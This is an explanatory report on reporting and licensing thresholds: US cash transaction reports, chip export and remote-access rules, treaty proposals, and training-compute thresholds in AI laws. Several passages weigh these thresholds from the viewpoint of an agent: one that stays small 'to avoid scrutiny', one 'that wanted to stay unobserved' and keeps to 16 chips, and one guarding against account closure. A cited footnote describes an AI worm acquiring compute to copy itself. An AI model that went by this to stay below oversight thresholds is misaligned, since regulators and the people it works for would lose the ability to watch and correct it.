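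A bank has to file a Currency Transaction Report when a customer's cash transactions total more than $10,000 in a day, even if it suspects nothing. The form has 57 fields and covers both the person who brings the money and the person or business it belongs to. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a US Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, reports that some banks start collecting details from anyone who brings in $500, in case later transactions that day take the total above the threshold. Others wait until a transaction exceeds it.

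FinCEN estimated in 2020 that filing a report takes about 8 minutes, and GAO calculated from FinCEN's figures that it costs an average of $3.40. Three bank and credit union representatives thought the estimates reasonable. Others put the cost higher, at $10 to $81, because managers and compliance staff check the forms. One said the branch manager's review alone could take 45 minutes.

Suppose that the coin laundries from the earlier example deposit $11,000 on each of 250 banking days. The bank files 250 reports on $2.75 million of takings. The reports cost $850 (0.03% of the takings) at $3.40 each, or $20,250 (0.7%) at $81 each. Even if the bank passes the full cost on in fees, the lower amount is too small to affect the laundries' growth, though the higher one could matter to a business with thin margins. A deposit of $110,000 needs the same single form as one of $11,000, so if the laundries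 grow by making larger deposits, the cost of reporting falls as a share of their takings.

Banks can exempt government bodies, companies on the main stock exchanges and certain other businesses from these reports. About 6,000 companies had exchange listings, while nearly 11 million business customers appeared in reports in fiscal 2023. An unlisted business can also qualify if no more than half of its revenue comes from activities that FinCEN excludes, such as gambling or selling cars. But the bank has to review the exemption every year, and representatives of large and regional banks told GAO that this was generally slower, costlier and riskier than filing reports. The laundries might well qualify, but their bank might still file a report every time.

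### The European cash limit and the international standard

The European Union will cap some cash payments at a similar amount. From July 10, 2027, its anti-money-laundering regulation will forbid anyone to pay or accept more than €10,000 in cash for goods or services, whether in one payment or several linked ones. Countries may keep or introduce lower limits. Sales between people who aren't acting professionally are exempt. People may still deposit more than €10,000 in cash at a bank, but the bank will have to report it. Businesses covered by the regulation will also have to identify customers who make one-off cash transactions of €3,000 or more.

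The cap limits how a company can pay but not how much it can spend. A company that wants a €12,000 van can pay by bank transfer, so the cap is at most an inconvenience, because the payment has to leave a record. That requirement could prevent the purchase for a buyer who has a large amount of cash and no good explanation for it.

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects countries to require checks on people who make large transactions without an account. Its threshold for these occasional transactions is 15,000 dollars or euros, but only 1,000 for crypto. It also allows countries to relax the travel rule for international transfers of up to 1,000 dollars or euros. The US rule is looser, starting at $3,000. The EU is stricter for crypto, and since the end of 2024 has required crypto companies to send identifying information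 with transfers of any size.

### Why a fortune that stays still may cross no threshold

Apart from the identity check, every rule in the table applies only when money moves. Suppose a company sells a warehouse and the buyer wires $5 million to the company's bank. The bank checked the company's identity years ago and now keeps a record of the wire. If nothing looks suspicious, nobody sends FinCEN a report. The money can then stay in the account for ten years without crossing another of these thresholds.

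Anyone who carries more than $10,000 in cash across the US border must report it. FinCEN estimates that 108,400 people and businesses file such reports each year (RegAlert, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal*, 2025). A car dealer or jeweller who receives more than $10,000 in cash must also file a form, but someone who keeps $1 million in a safe doesn't have to file either report.

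FinCEN considered extending the same approach to crypto that people hold in their own wallets rather than through a company. Under a 2020 proposal, banks and money services businesses would have kept records of customers' transactions above $3,000 with such wallets and reported those above $10,000. National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules* notes that banks would have had to collect details about people they had no relationship with. FinCEN dropped the proposal in October 2026. Even under the proposal, crypto that never moved would not have triggered a report.

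Money that isn't moved can still be visible in other ways. US banks report interest of $10 or more a year to the tax office, and a balance of $250 earns that much at a 4% interest rate. The tax office would therefore learn about the warehouse money through the interest, although the money would not appear in FinCEN's reports. Cash in a safe earns no interest, so it would not be reported this way.

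A few rules depend on a balance. US residents, citizens and companies must report their foreign accounts to FinCEN if the accounts together held more than $10,000 at any point in the year. The account holder files the report, which lists each account's bank, number and highest balance. If the warehouse money were in Zurich, the company would have to report it every year, even if it never moved, but it wouldn't have to file this report if the money were in Ohio. Under a similar income tax rule, an unmarried taxpayer living in the US must list foreign financial assets if they total more than $50,000 at the end of the year or $75,000 at any time during it.

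The foreign account report adds a step in compliance work, along with a penalty that can grow with holdings. The form takes about as long for $11,000 as for $5 million, so the work shrinks relative to holdings for an honest holder. But the maximum penalty for deliberately failing to file is a fixed sum or half the balance, whichever is larger, so hiding $5 million puts up to $2.5 million at risk.

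### How often investigators use the reports

Banks and other businesses filed 20.9 million Currency Transaction Reports in fiscal 2023, up from 12.9 million in 2002. The number reached about 21.5 million in 2025, according to a letter from the House Financial Services Committee (2026) to FinCEN.

Law enforcement agencies open few of these reports. GAO examined more than 167 million reports from fiscal years 2014 to 2023 and found that agencies had opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search system. Agencies had more time to open older reports, but even for those from 2014 the share was only 7.6%. Some agencies also download the reports into their own systems. Counting those systems too, GAO found that agencies opened less than 3% of the ten years' reports during 2023.

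These figures measure use only roughly. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them, or read the useful details on a results page without opening a report. Reports also don't have independent chances of being used. If the laundries produce 250 reports a year, an investigator who searches for their name may find all 250, while reports on a business that nobody investigates may stay unopened. An honest business's exposure therefore depends mostly on whether an investigator searches for it, and each additional report adds little.

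The size of a transaction is also a weak guide to whether anyone will look at it. Agencies opened about 3.4% of reports on more than $50,000 in 2023, compared with 2.2% of those on smaller amounts. The type of business made a bigger difference:

| Reports | Share that agencies opened in fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|
| Filed by money services businesses | 9.8% |
| Filed by casinos | 4.3% |
| Filed by banks and credit unions | 2.7% |
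| Involving food and drink shops | 1.8% |
| Involving petrol stations | 1.5% |

The first three rows cover reports from fiscal 2019 to 2023, and the last two go back to 2014. None includes the FBI's internal system.

Investigators still find the reports useful. GAO surveyed the 327 agencies with direct access, and 60% replied. It estimated that 96% had used cash reports in the previous three years and 91% considered them important. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) are among the heaviest users. In fiscal 2025, nearly 67% of their investigations had a main subject who appeared in a cash report, according to the IRS.

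That percentage doesn't show that the reports led to the investigations, since anyone who runs a cash business is likely to appear in a cash report. The IRS traced 11.7% of its investigations directly to a Bank Secrecy Act filing. Of those, 9.2% began with cash reports and 89.3% with suspicious activity reports, according to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*. These figures suggest that roughly one investigation in a hundred began with a cash report. Cash reports are mainly useful for learning more about people already under suspicion.

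### How inflation tightens a fixed threshold

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in a 1972 regulation. People often date it to 1970, when Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act, but the Act contained no figure. The threshold has never changed. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been $72,880 in 2023, about 7.3 times as high.

A business can cross the threshold without growing. If the laundries deposit $9,000 a day and their prices rise by 3% a year, the deposit passes $10,000 during the fourth year, although they wash the same amount of clothing. At the same rate, a shop that deposits $5,000 a day would take a little over 23 years. An agent that kept its real size constant to avoid scrutiny would still face it eventually.

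Inflation only partly explains why reports have multiplied. The government has also required more kinds of business to file, and software finds combinations of transactions that a teller would have missed. Card payments have reduced the number of reports. But the threshold still has a large effect on the total. GAO calculated that a threshold of $20,000 would have cut the reports filed in 2023 by 65%, so most reports concern amounts between $10,000 and $20,000. A threshold fully adjusted for inflation would have eliminated at least 90% of the reports filed in each year since 2014.

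### The arguments over raising it

Banks want a higher threshold mainly because they bear the cost. Of 13 banks and credit unions that GAO interviewed, six suggested a threshold between $15,000 and $30,000, and two suggested $100,000 or more. Privacy groups object that the government is building a database of lawful behaviour. Anthony (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, adds that the large number of reports also burdens FinCEN, and cites an estimate that banks spend $59 billion on the whole reporting system.

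That estimate is a poor guide to how much a higher cash threshold would save. At $3.40 each, 21.5 million cash reports cost about $73 million. Even at $81 each, the highest figure GAO heard, they cost about $1.7 billion, or 3% of $59 billion. Most of the spending must therefore go on other duties, such as monitoring accounts and investigating suspicious transactions. A higher threshold would also save some work on customers who try to stay below it, however.

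Law enforcement agencies mostly want to keep the current threshold. GAO estimates that 76% think an increase would make it harder for them to fight crime, and 52% think a lower threshold would help them. A cash report can identify the person who physically carried the money, which ordinary bank records may not do. Criminals also know about the threshold, and their attempts to avoid it make them easier to detect. Homeland Security investigators said a higher threshold could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about the rule. The IRS's criminal investigators said an increase would seriously harm their work and disputed GAO's view that the Treasury could raise the threshold without making the reports less valuable.

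However, 64% of agencies told GAO that they could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports if cash reports had been unavailable. That weakens the case for keeping every cash report, although a bank has to notice something wrong before it files a suspicious activity report. The data on opened reports suggest that widening exemptions for petrol stations and grocery shops would work better than simply raising the threshold. It would remove many reports that investigators rarely open, while keeping the threshold low for money services businesses, whose reports they open far more often. GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports through a higher threshold, wider exemptions or both. FinCEN agreed, but GAO still listed all four of its recommendations as open after asking about progress in September 2025.

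### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. It wanted banks to devote more attention to high-risk customers and less to low-risk ones, and examiners to stop substituting their own judgement for a bank's reasonable assessment. The proposal did not change any reporting threshold. Republican leaders of the House Financial Services Committee objected in June, and members of both parties pressed FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, in July. She replied that thresholds were under discussion at the highest levels of the Treasury (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

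Congress could also raise the thresholds itself. A bill from Representative Barry Loudermilk would raise the threshold for cash reports to $30,000 and the one for suspicious activity reports from $5,000 to $10,000, according to CU Times (2025). It would also adjust the cash threshold for inflation at regular intervals, to keep its real value from falling again. FindKnowDo's *Banking Associations Push for Updates to BSA Thresholds* reports that bankers' associations in all 50 states support this bill and a similar one.

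Most recently, on November 6, 2026, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve announced that they were withdrawing a 2020 proposal to lower the threshold for the recordkeeping and travel rules from $3,000 to $250 for international transfers. The Block's *US Treasury walks back crypto surveillance 'travel rule' proposal* (2026) quotes FinCEN's explanation that the crypto industry had changed since the proposal, and reports that crypto groups welcomed the decision. Both rules keep the $3,000 threshold, which dates from 1995, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). Some commenters had argued that inflation justified raising the threshold instead. Friling Law's *Weekly Regulatory Update* (December 2, 2026) reminded banks that the withdrawal did not remove any existing duty.

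As of early December 2026, the cash threshold was still $10,000. In September, Bessent had discussed raising it for long-standing customers, which he presented as relief for community banks, but the Treasury had published no figures. Such a rule might, for example, keep the threshold at $10,000 for a new customer and raise it to $30,000 after five years. The laundries' $11,000 deposit would then produce a report at a new bank but not at their old one. A company with an old account would become more valuable to anyone who wanted to move cash unnoticed, so banks would have to check whether long-standing customers had changed owners.

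## Identity checks and licences for large amounts of computing power

A bank learns about its customers' money mainly when the money moves. A company that rents out computing power sees more, because it houses the chips and charges for them by the hour. Several proposals would use what these companies know much as governments use bank records. By December 2026 the United States had put only a narrow part of these proposals into force. That part affects far fewer people than the cash rules do, but a licence is a much heavier burden than a form that takes a bank eight minutes to complete.

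### What a cloud provider knows about its customers

A provider can work out roughly how much computation a customer has used from the bill. Take the H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres. In the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training, it can perform about 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, so the most that a customer can have done is

number of chips × hours × 3,600 × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP.

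A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours, which is at most 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The actual total is lower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they average 40% of their top speed, it is about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The provider can calculate the maximum from its invoices but can only estimate the actual total.

Providers have a harder time telling what a computation was for. Training a large model and running one for many users both take a lot of chips, and some providers sell services that make it impossible for them to read a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest looking at how the customer wants the chips grouped and networked, which tends to differ between training and running. Customers usually specify this when they order, so the provider could make a reasonable guess without seeing any code.

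The provider can also cut a customer off at any time, whereas a government can't recall a chip after it has been exported. This is why Egan and Heim considered rented computing power easier to control than chip sales. An agent that rents computing power therefore gets less from the money it spends on protection, because backups and guarded buildings may protect chips that its principal owns but won't stop a provider from closing an account.

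### Checks that begin at the scale of frontier training

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that identity checks should start only when a customer approached the amount of computation used to train leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Only a handful of models would have met this threshold. Some customers agree on the total computation in advance, but others buy more as they go, so providers would have to monitor usage and begin the check before a customer reached the threshold.

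The customer would have to supply its registration documents, the names of its directors and owners, and a general account of how it would use the computing power. If it planned to rent the chips to someone else, the provider might have to look into that too. The provider would report customers to the government only if they matched a high-risk profile. Possible warning signs included unclear funding, links to a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than the leading models needed.

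This check would be a tiny step cost for an honest company. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which would take around 14 million H100-hours at 40% of top speed. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, that would cost $35 million. If the paperwork cost $20,000, it would add less than 0.06%, although the company might still mind disclosing information about itself.

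A footnote in the paper describes an AI program that spreads like a computer worm and tries to acquire computing power to copy itself. Egan and Heim wanted checks to confirm that anyone given access is a legitimate legal entity. However, a threshold at the scale of GPT-4's training would miss such a program if each copy needed only a few chips.

The paper also warns that a threshold for computing power could have little effect until a provider pays a serious fine, as happened with cash reporting in banking. US regulators did not enforce the cash-reporting rule between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, reporting rose sharply, and so did customers' attempts to avoid it.

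### The 2024 proposal to identify every foreign customer

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule, which would have required US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however little it rented. Banks likewise check identity when someone opens an account, whatever the amount. Providers would have recorded details such as the customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses. They would also have had to ask American customers enough to establish that they weren't foreign.

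A second part of the proposal did depend on size. It would have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department left the technical definition of such a model for later.

The two approaches would have distributed the burden very differently, with checks on everyone falling hardest on small customers and the providers that serve them. If a check cost $5, it would use up half of a provider's first month of revenue from a customer who rented a $10 server, but almost none of the revenue from one who rented 1,000 H100s. But customers couldn't have avoided an identity check by staying small, so the check would have given nobody a reason to stop growing.

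The identity checks were based on an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021, and the training reports were based on President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had adopted the proposal. The 2021 order remained in force, but the department does not appear to have finalized the identity checks. Apart from sanctions and export rules, a foreign customer of an American cloud company therefore still seems to face only the checks that the company chooses to make.

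### The AI Diffusion Rule, which never took effect in practice

The Biden administration tried a different approach in its last days with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required a licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world. The rule put 18 close partners in its most favoured tier and limited how much computing power many other countries could import, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

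The rule applied to chips above a certain total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. Multiplying by the number of bits keeps a chip from scoring higher just because its maker quotes its speed on shorter numbers. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives the main threshold as 4,800 per chip, less than a third of an H100's score. The rule could also apply to chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if they met a second test.

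Small buyers could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, still objected that the rule was far too broad because it covered a vast range of mainstream products, including some for consumers, regardless of their use or how small the cluster was (SIA, 2025).

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026. Nobody had to obtain a licence under it, but companies that prepared for it had already spent money doing so.

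### How the November 2026 rule works

The replacement covers a gap in the older controls. Companies based in China could not lawfully buy the fastest American chips, but they could apparently rent them in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), chip demand fell in China and rose in nearby countries, where new data centres rented computing power to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips. BIS (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop companies from getting round the restrictions like this.

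BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies, meaning those that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed group has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

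A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Dividing that by the H100's 15,800 gives about 760 chips, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA quotes from TechCrunch. The number depends heavily on the age of the chip:

| Nvidia chip | Year announced | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,800 | 760 |
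| B200 | 2024 | 36,000 | 330 |

This is much less computing power than Egan and Heim had in mind. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would take a little over two years to repeat GPT-4's training. The threshold also measures capacity rather than total use. A restricted company that rents 1,000 H100s for a day is above it, while one that rents 700 for ten years is below it, despite doing more than 2,500 times as much computation.

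A supplier that wants to ship H100s to a data centre in Norway first has to ask whether the data centre's customers are restricted companies. According to Jones Day, a supplier counts as knowing about a forbidden use if it is aware of a high probability of one. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier can't simply go ahead, because Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that officials will presume it knew of a forbidden use. The supplier therefore has good reason to want written records of the data centre's own identity checks.

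If the data centre will give a restricted company access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, the supplier needs a licence, and BIS will decide each application individually. If no licence is necessary, the supplier must still tell the data centre that a later change of use could require one. For example, if the Norwegian company buys the chips for local customers and signs a contract with a Chinese company two years later, it then needs its own licence, even though the chips have not moved.

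Dividing the chips between buildings doesn't necessarily keep an operator below the threshold. Two halls that each provide 500 H100s to the same restricted company are below it separately but above it together. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that BIS adds up data centres whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so the halls could be in different cities. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves restricted companies from the rest.

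It is less clear whether several restricted companies count together towards the threshold. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another, and the law firms' summaries vary in the same way. If the companies do count together, three customers with 300 H100s each could put the data centre over the threshold, and one customer's growth could create a licence problem for the other two.

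The rule also covers indirect access, such as when a Norwegian AI company uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company or to supply models to one. A data centre may therefore have to learn about its customers' customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that existing contracts may not entitle the data centre to that information.

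Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. After that they may face restrictions on future exports. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer consider it unclear exactly which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

There is one exemption, for commercial recommender systems. A Chinese shopping site can rent 5,000 H100s to decide which shoes to show each visitor, provided that the chips do nothing else and someone files the necessary notice with BIS. According to Greenberg Traurig, a qualifying system must not generate new text, images or other content, so the site can't use the exemption for a chatbot.

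### A step cost that could turn into a cap

The cost of a licence depends mostly on whether BIS grants it. If it does, the data centre pays for lawyers, records and delay, and may pass these costs on to the customer. Suppose it passes on $400,000 a year, and each H100 earns the Chinese customer $4,000 a year after rent. The customer must then rent another 100 chips to recover the cost, so the dominated range runs from about 760 to 860 chips. A customer that wants 800 chips should therefore stay at the threshold, but the licence is worth paying for if it wants 2,000.

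If BIS refuses, 12,000,000 TPP is effectively a cap for that customer. These figures are invented, and the rule is too new for there to be a record of how often BIS approves. A data centre might also avoid the trouble by refusing to rent that much to any restricted company, which would create a cap that the government had not formally imposed.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also questions whether BIS has the authority to regulate this service at all. BIS previously advised that providing computing power was not subject to export controls, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access. BIS now maintains that the law has forbidden these arrangements since 2023, a claim Morrison Foerster call contestable. Until a court decides, data centre operators have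 to weigh the cost of a licence against the chance that they don't need one.

### Whom the rule does not touch

Most companies that rent computing power need no licence under the 12,000,000 threshold. An American start-up can rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia, and a German company with no restricted owners or customers can do the same in Frankfurt. The German company may have to answer questions about its ownership, because its provider needs the answers to buy more chips. A Chinese company that rents 500 H100s in Norway is below the threshold if BIS counts it separately.

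Data centres inside the United States also seem to be outside the rule. The duty arises when someone exports chips or transfers them abroad, although BIS describes the rule as covering data centres "wherever located". Chips that an American company buys and keeps in Virginia would probably not trigger it. The 2024 proposal would have applied to a restricted company that rents those chips, if the department had adopted it.

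The rule has no direct effect on an agent that works for an ordinary American business, such as the coin laundries, whether it rents a few chips to forecast demand or thousands to train a model. The 12,000,000 threshold would apply only if the agent began supplying restricted companies from abroad. Who owns the principal and whom the principal serves therefore matter more than how much computing power the agent gathers.

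A separate part of the November rule has no such size threshold. Sending even one advanced chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, because BIS considers the risk of smuggling higher there. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must still send BIS a monthly report. The report includes the parties and their ultimate parents, the type and quantity of chips, and their TPP (National Law Review, 2026).

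### Thresholds for owning chips

Someone who buys chips and runs them at home or in a private data centre has no cloud provider monitoring their use. Egan and Heim suggested that large companies could keep similar records of their own use, but left the details for later work. A government that wants to know about these holdings has to count the chips directly.

Biden's 2023 order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster to tell the Commerce Department where it was and how powerful it was. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, for machines in a single data centre with network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. That is about 100,000 H100s counting 16-bit operations, but only about 50,000 counting 8-bit operations, which the chip performs twice as fast. The order did not specify which to use,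 a problem that total processing performance (TPP) avoids.

The order also counted only machines in one data centre. A company with 60,000 H100s in each of two cities would have been below the threshold on the 16-bit count, even if it used them as one machine. The 2026 rule on linked data centres covers that kind of arrangement. The reporting duty ended with the order. The November 2026 rule doesn't replace it, because a company that runs its own chips in the United States reports nothing under that rule.

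Other governments may begin to ask data centres for information. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

American rules also limit how many chips some buyers can own. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, BIS will consider exports of certain chips to China if the buyer has checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. An exporter's shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of what it ships to American customers. This limit rises and falls with American sales, so officials don't have to keep adjusting it as chips improve.

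### Treaty proposals that start at a few chips

People who want an international halt to the development of more powerful AI have proposed much lower thresholds. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development.

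MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require countries to find all computing clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s and move them into declared facilities, where inspectors could check how they were being used. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, so the threshold would cover many universities and small companies. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the amount above which the treaty would forbid a training run.

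The 16-H100 limit is a scrutiny threshold for holders that accept monitoring and a cap for those that do not. A data centre that accepts inspectors could own thousands of H100s and go on running permitted models, but a company that wants to keep its chips unmonitored in its own basement could not lawfully own 17. An agent that wanted to stay unobserved would therefore be limited to 16, while one that accepted monitoring could keep growing until it reached the limits on training.

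Anthony Aguirre, director of the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, proposes a much higher limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would ban running AI systems at more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, however closely officials watched them. Biden's order set the same figure but required only a report.

| Rule or proposal | Size in H100s | What happens above it | Status |
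|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | About 8 | Ownership is illegal without monitoring | Proposal |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 16 | Chips must go to a monitored facility | Proposal |
| November 2026 rule | About 760 | Providing access to restricted companies requires a licence | In force |
| Biden's 2023 order | 50,000 to 100,000 | The owner reports the cluster to the government | Revoked |
| Aguirre | 50,000 to 100,000 | Running an AI system this fast is forbidden | Proposal |

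The people who most fear undetected training propose the lowest thresholds. Many small clusters could together do the work of a large one, so a treaty that covered only the largest clusters would leave room to cheat. But with low thresholds, inspectors would have to deal with many owners who pose no danger.

### Privacy, cost and the risk of driving business away

Egan and Heim answer privacy objections by pointing out that providers already measure usage for billing. That answer works well for a threshold based only on quantity. But the November 2026 rule requires data centre operators to know who ultimately owns their customers, whom those customers serve and whether they are training models for someone else. A customer may want to keep its business partners secret more than anything else. The rule therefore intrudes more than a count of chip-hours would, even on customers far below the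 threshold, because a provider has to ask them all to find out which are restricted.

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States on fighting financial crime in 2022. They expected a scheme for computing power to be much cheaper, because it would affect only a small number of customers at a few very large providers. The November rule requires a licence for only a few arrangements, but suppliers must question even foreign data centres that have no restricted customers, so much of the cost falls on companies that will never cross the threshold.

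Another worry is that customers will go elsewhere. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese access to American cloud services partly because they thought it would reduce American companies' market share and encourage China to concentrate on its own technology. Checks and a threshold would let most of the business continue, and agreements with other countries would leave customers fewer alternatives.

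The November rule is harder to escape by moving, because it is tied to the chip. A Chinese company that leaves a data centre in Norway for one in Kenya meets the same threshold if both use American chips. It could use Chinese chips instead, but according to Mondaq, BIS warned in 2025 that using advanced ones, such as Huawei's Ascend, also risked violating American export rules. That warning may have little effect inside China, where a company has more reason to please its own government. The rule could therefore limit access to American chips and still help their Chinese competitors.

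Like any fixed computing threshold, the 12,000,000 threshold becomes looser as better algorithms let people do more with the same computing power. It also covers more ordinary businesses as chips become faster and cheaper. At $2.50 an hour, renting 760 H100s costs about $16.6 million a year. If the price of computing power halved every two years, the same capacity would cost about $4.2 million a year after four years, and some companies would cross the threshold without spending more.

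Egan and Heim propose to keep adjusting the threshold. BIS has begun by inviting comments on its rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres. But the two ways the threshold becomes outdated call for opposite changes. A lower threshold would cover the more efficient developers but also more harmless customers, while a higher one would exempt both. Frequent changes also make planning harder, since a data centre may sign a five-year contract below the threshold and be above it in the third year.

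## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

The main AI safety laws apply according to how much computation a developer used to train a model, while chip rules depend on how much computing power someone supplies, rents or owns. A company that owns no chips still comes under the AI safety laws if it trains a large model on rented ones.

### How to count a training run

A language model contains parameters, numbers that training adjusts, and reads text in pieces called tokens, each about as long as a short word. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a total, which makes 2 operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or 4. For N parameters and D tokens of training text, therefore,

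training computation ≈ 6 × N × D.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, apply this rule to Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15.6 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

A more detailed calculation, which allows for the extra work that long texts require, gives 4.06 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The difference is only about 6%.

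The other method, which a cloud provider can use, estimates compute from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. Meta used 16,384 H100s. If they averaged 40% of their top speed, the run would have taken about 68 days. Erben and colleagues prefer this method for regulation because a developer can use it without disclosing its model's design. They report that the two methods usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two even when some of the inputs are guesses. This is accurate enough to show that Llama 3.1 is above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but a run that an outsider estimates at 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could be on either side.

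Estimates of training compute can depend heavily on which parameters are counted. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and Erben and colleagues count only those. By that method, a model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token and is trained on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Counting all its parameters would give 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

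The study would also exclude the many experiments that developers run and later discard. It would exclude the computation used to generate training text with another model too, since a developer can reuse the text. However, a recital in the EU's AI Act lists the generation of such text among the activities that count. If a developer uses 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to generate text and 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> for training, its total exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> only if the text generation counts.

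### What the thresholds switch on

The table gives the thresholds in enacted laws. The cost column covers only the computation, again assuming H100s running at 40% of their top speed and costing $2.50 an hour each.

| Law | Threshold | Cost of computation | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the Commission interprets it | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, for models that generate certain kinds of content | $175,000 | Documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
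| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | $17.5 million | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | $175 million | A public report on each new model, and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | $175 million | A published safety framework that the developer must follow |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Much the same as California's | $175 million | A safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours |

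The lower EU threshold is only indicative. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission had considered 10<sup>22</sup> in a working paper, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Either threshold would cover far more than the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10<sup>23</sup> in May 2025.

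The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations poses systemic risk, meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could seriously affect the European market. The developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against intruders. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so stopping at 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations makes these duties much less likely but doesn't rule them out.

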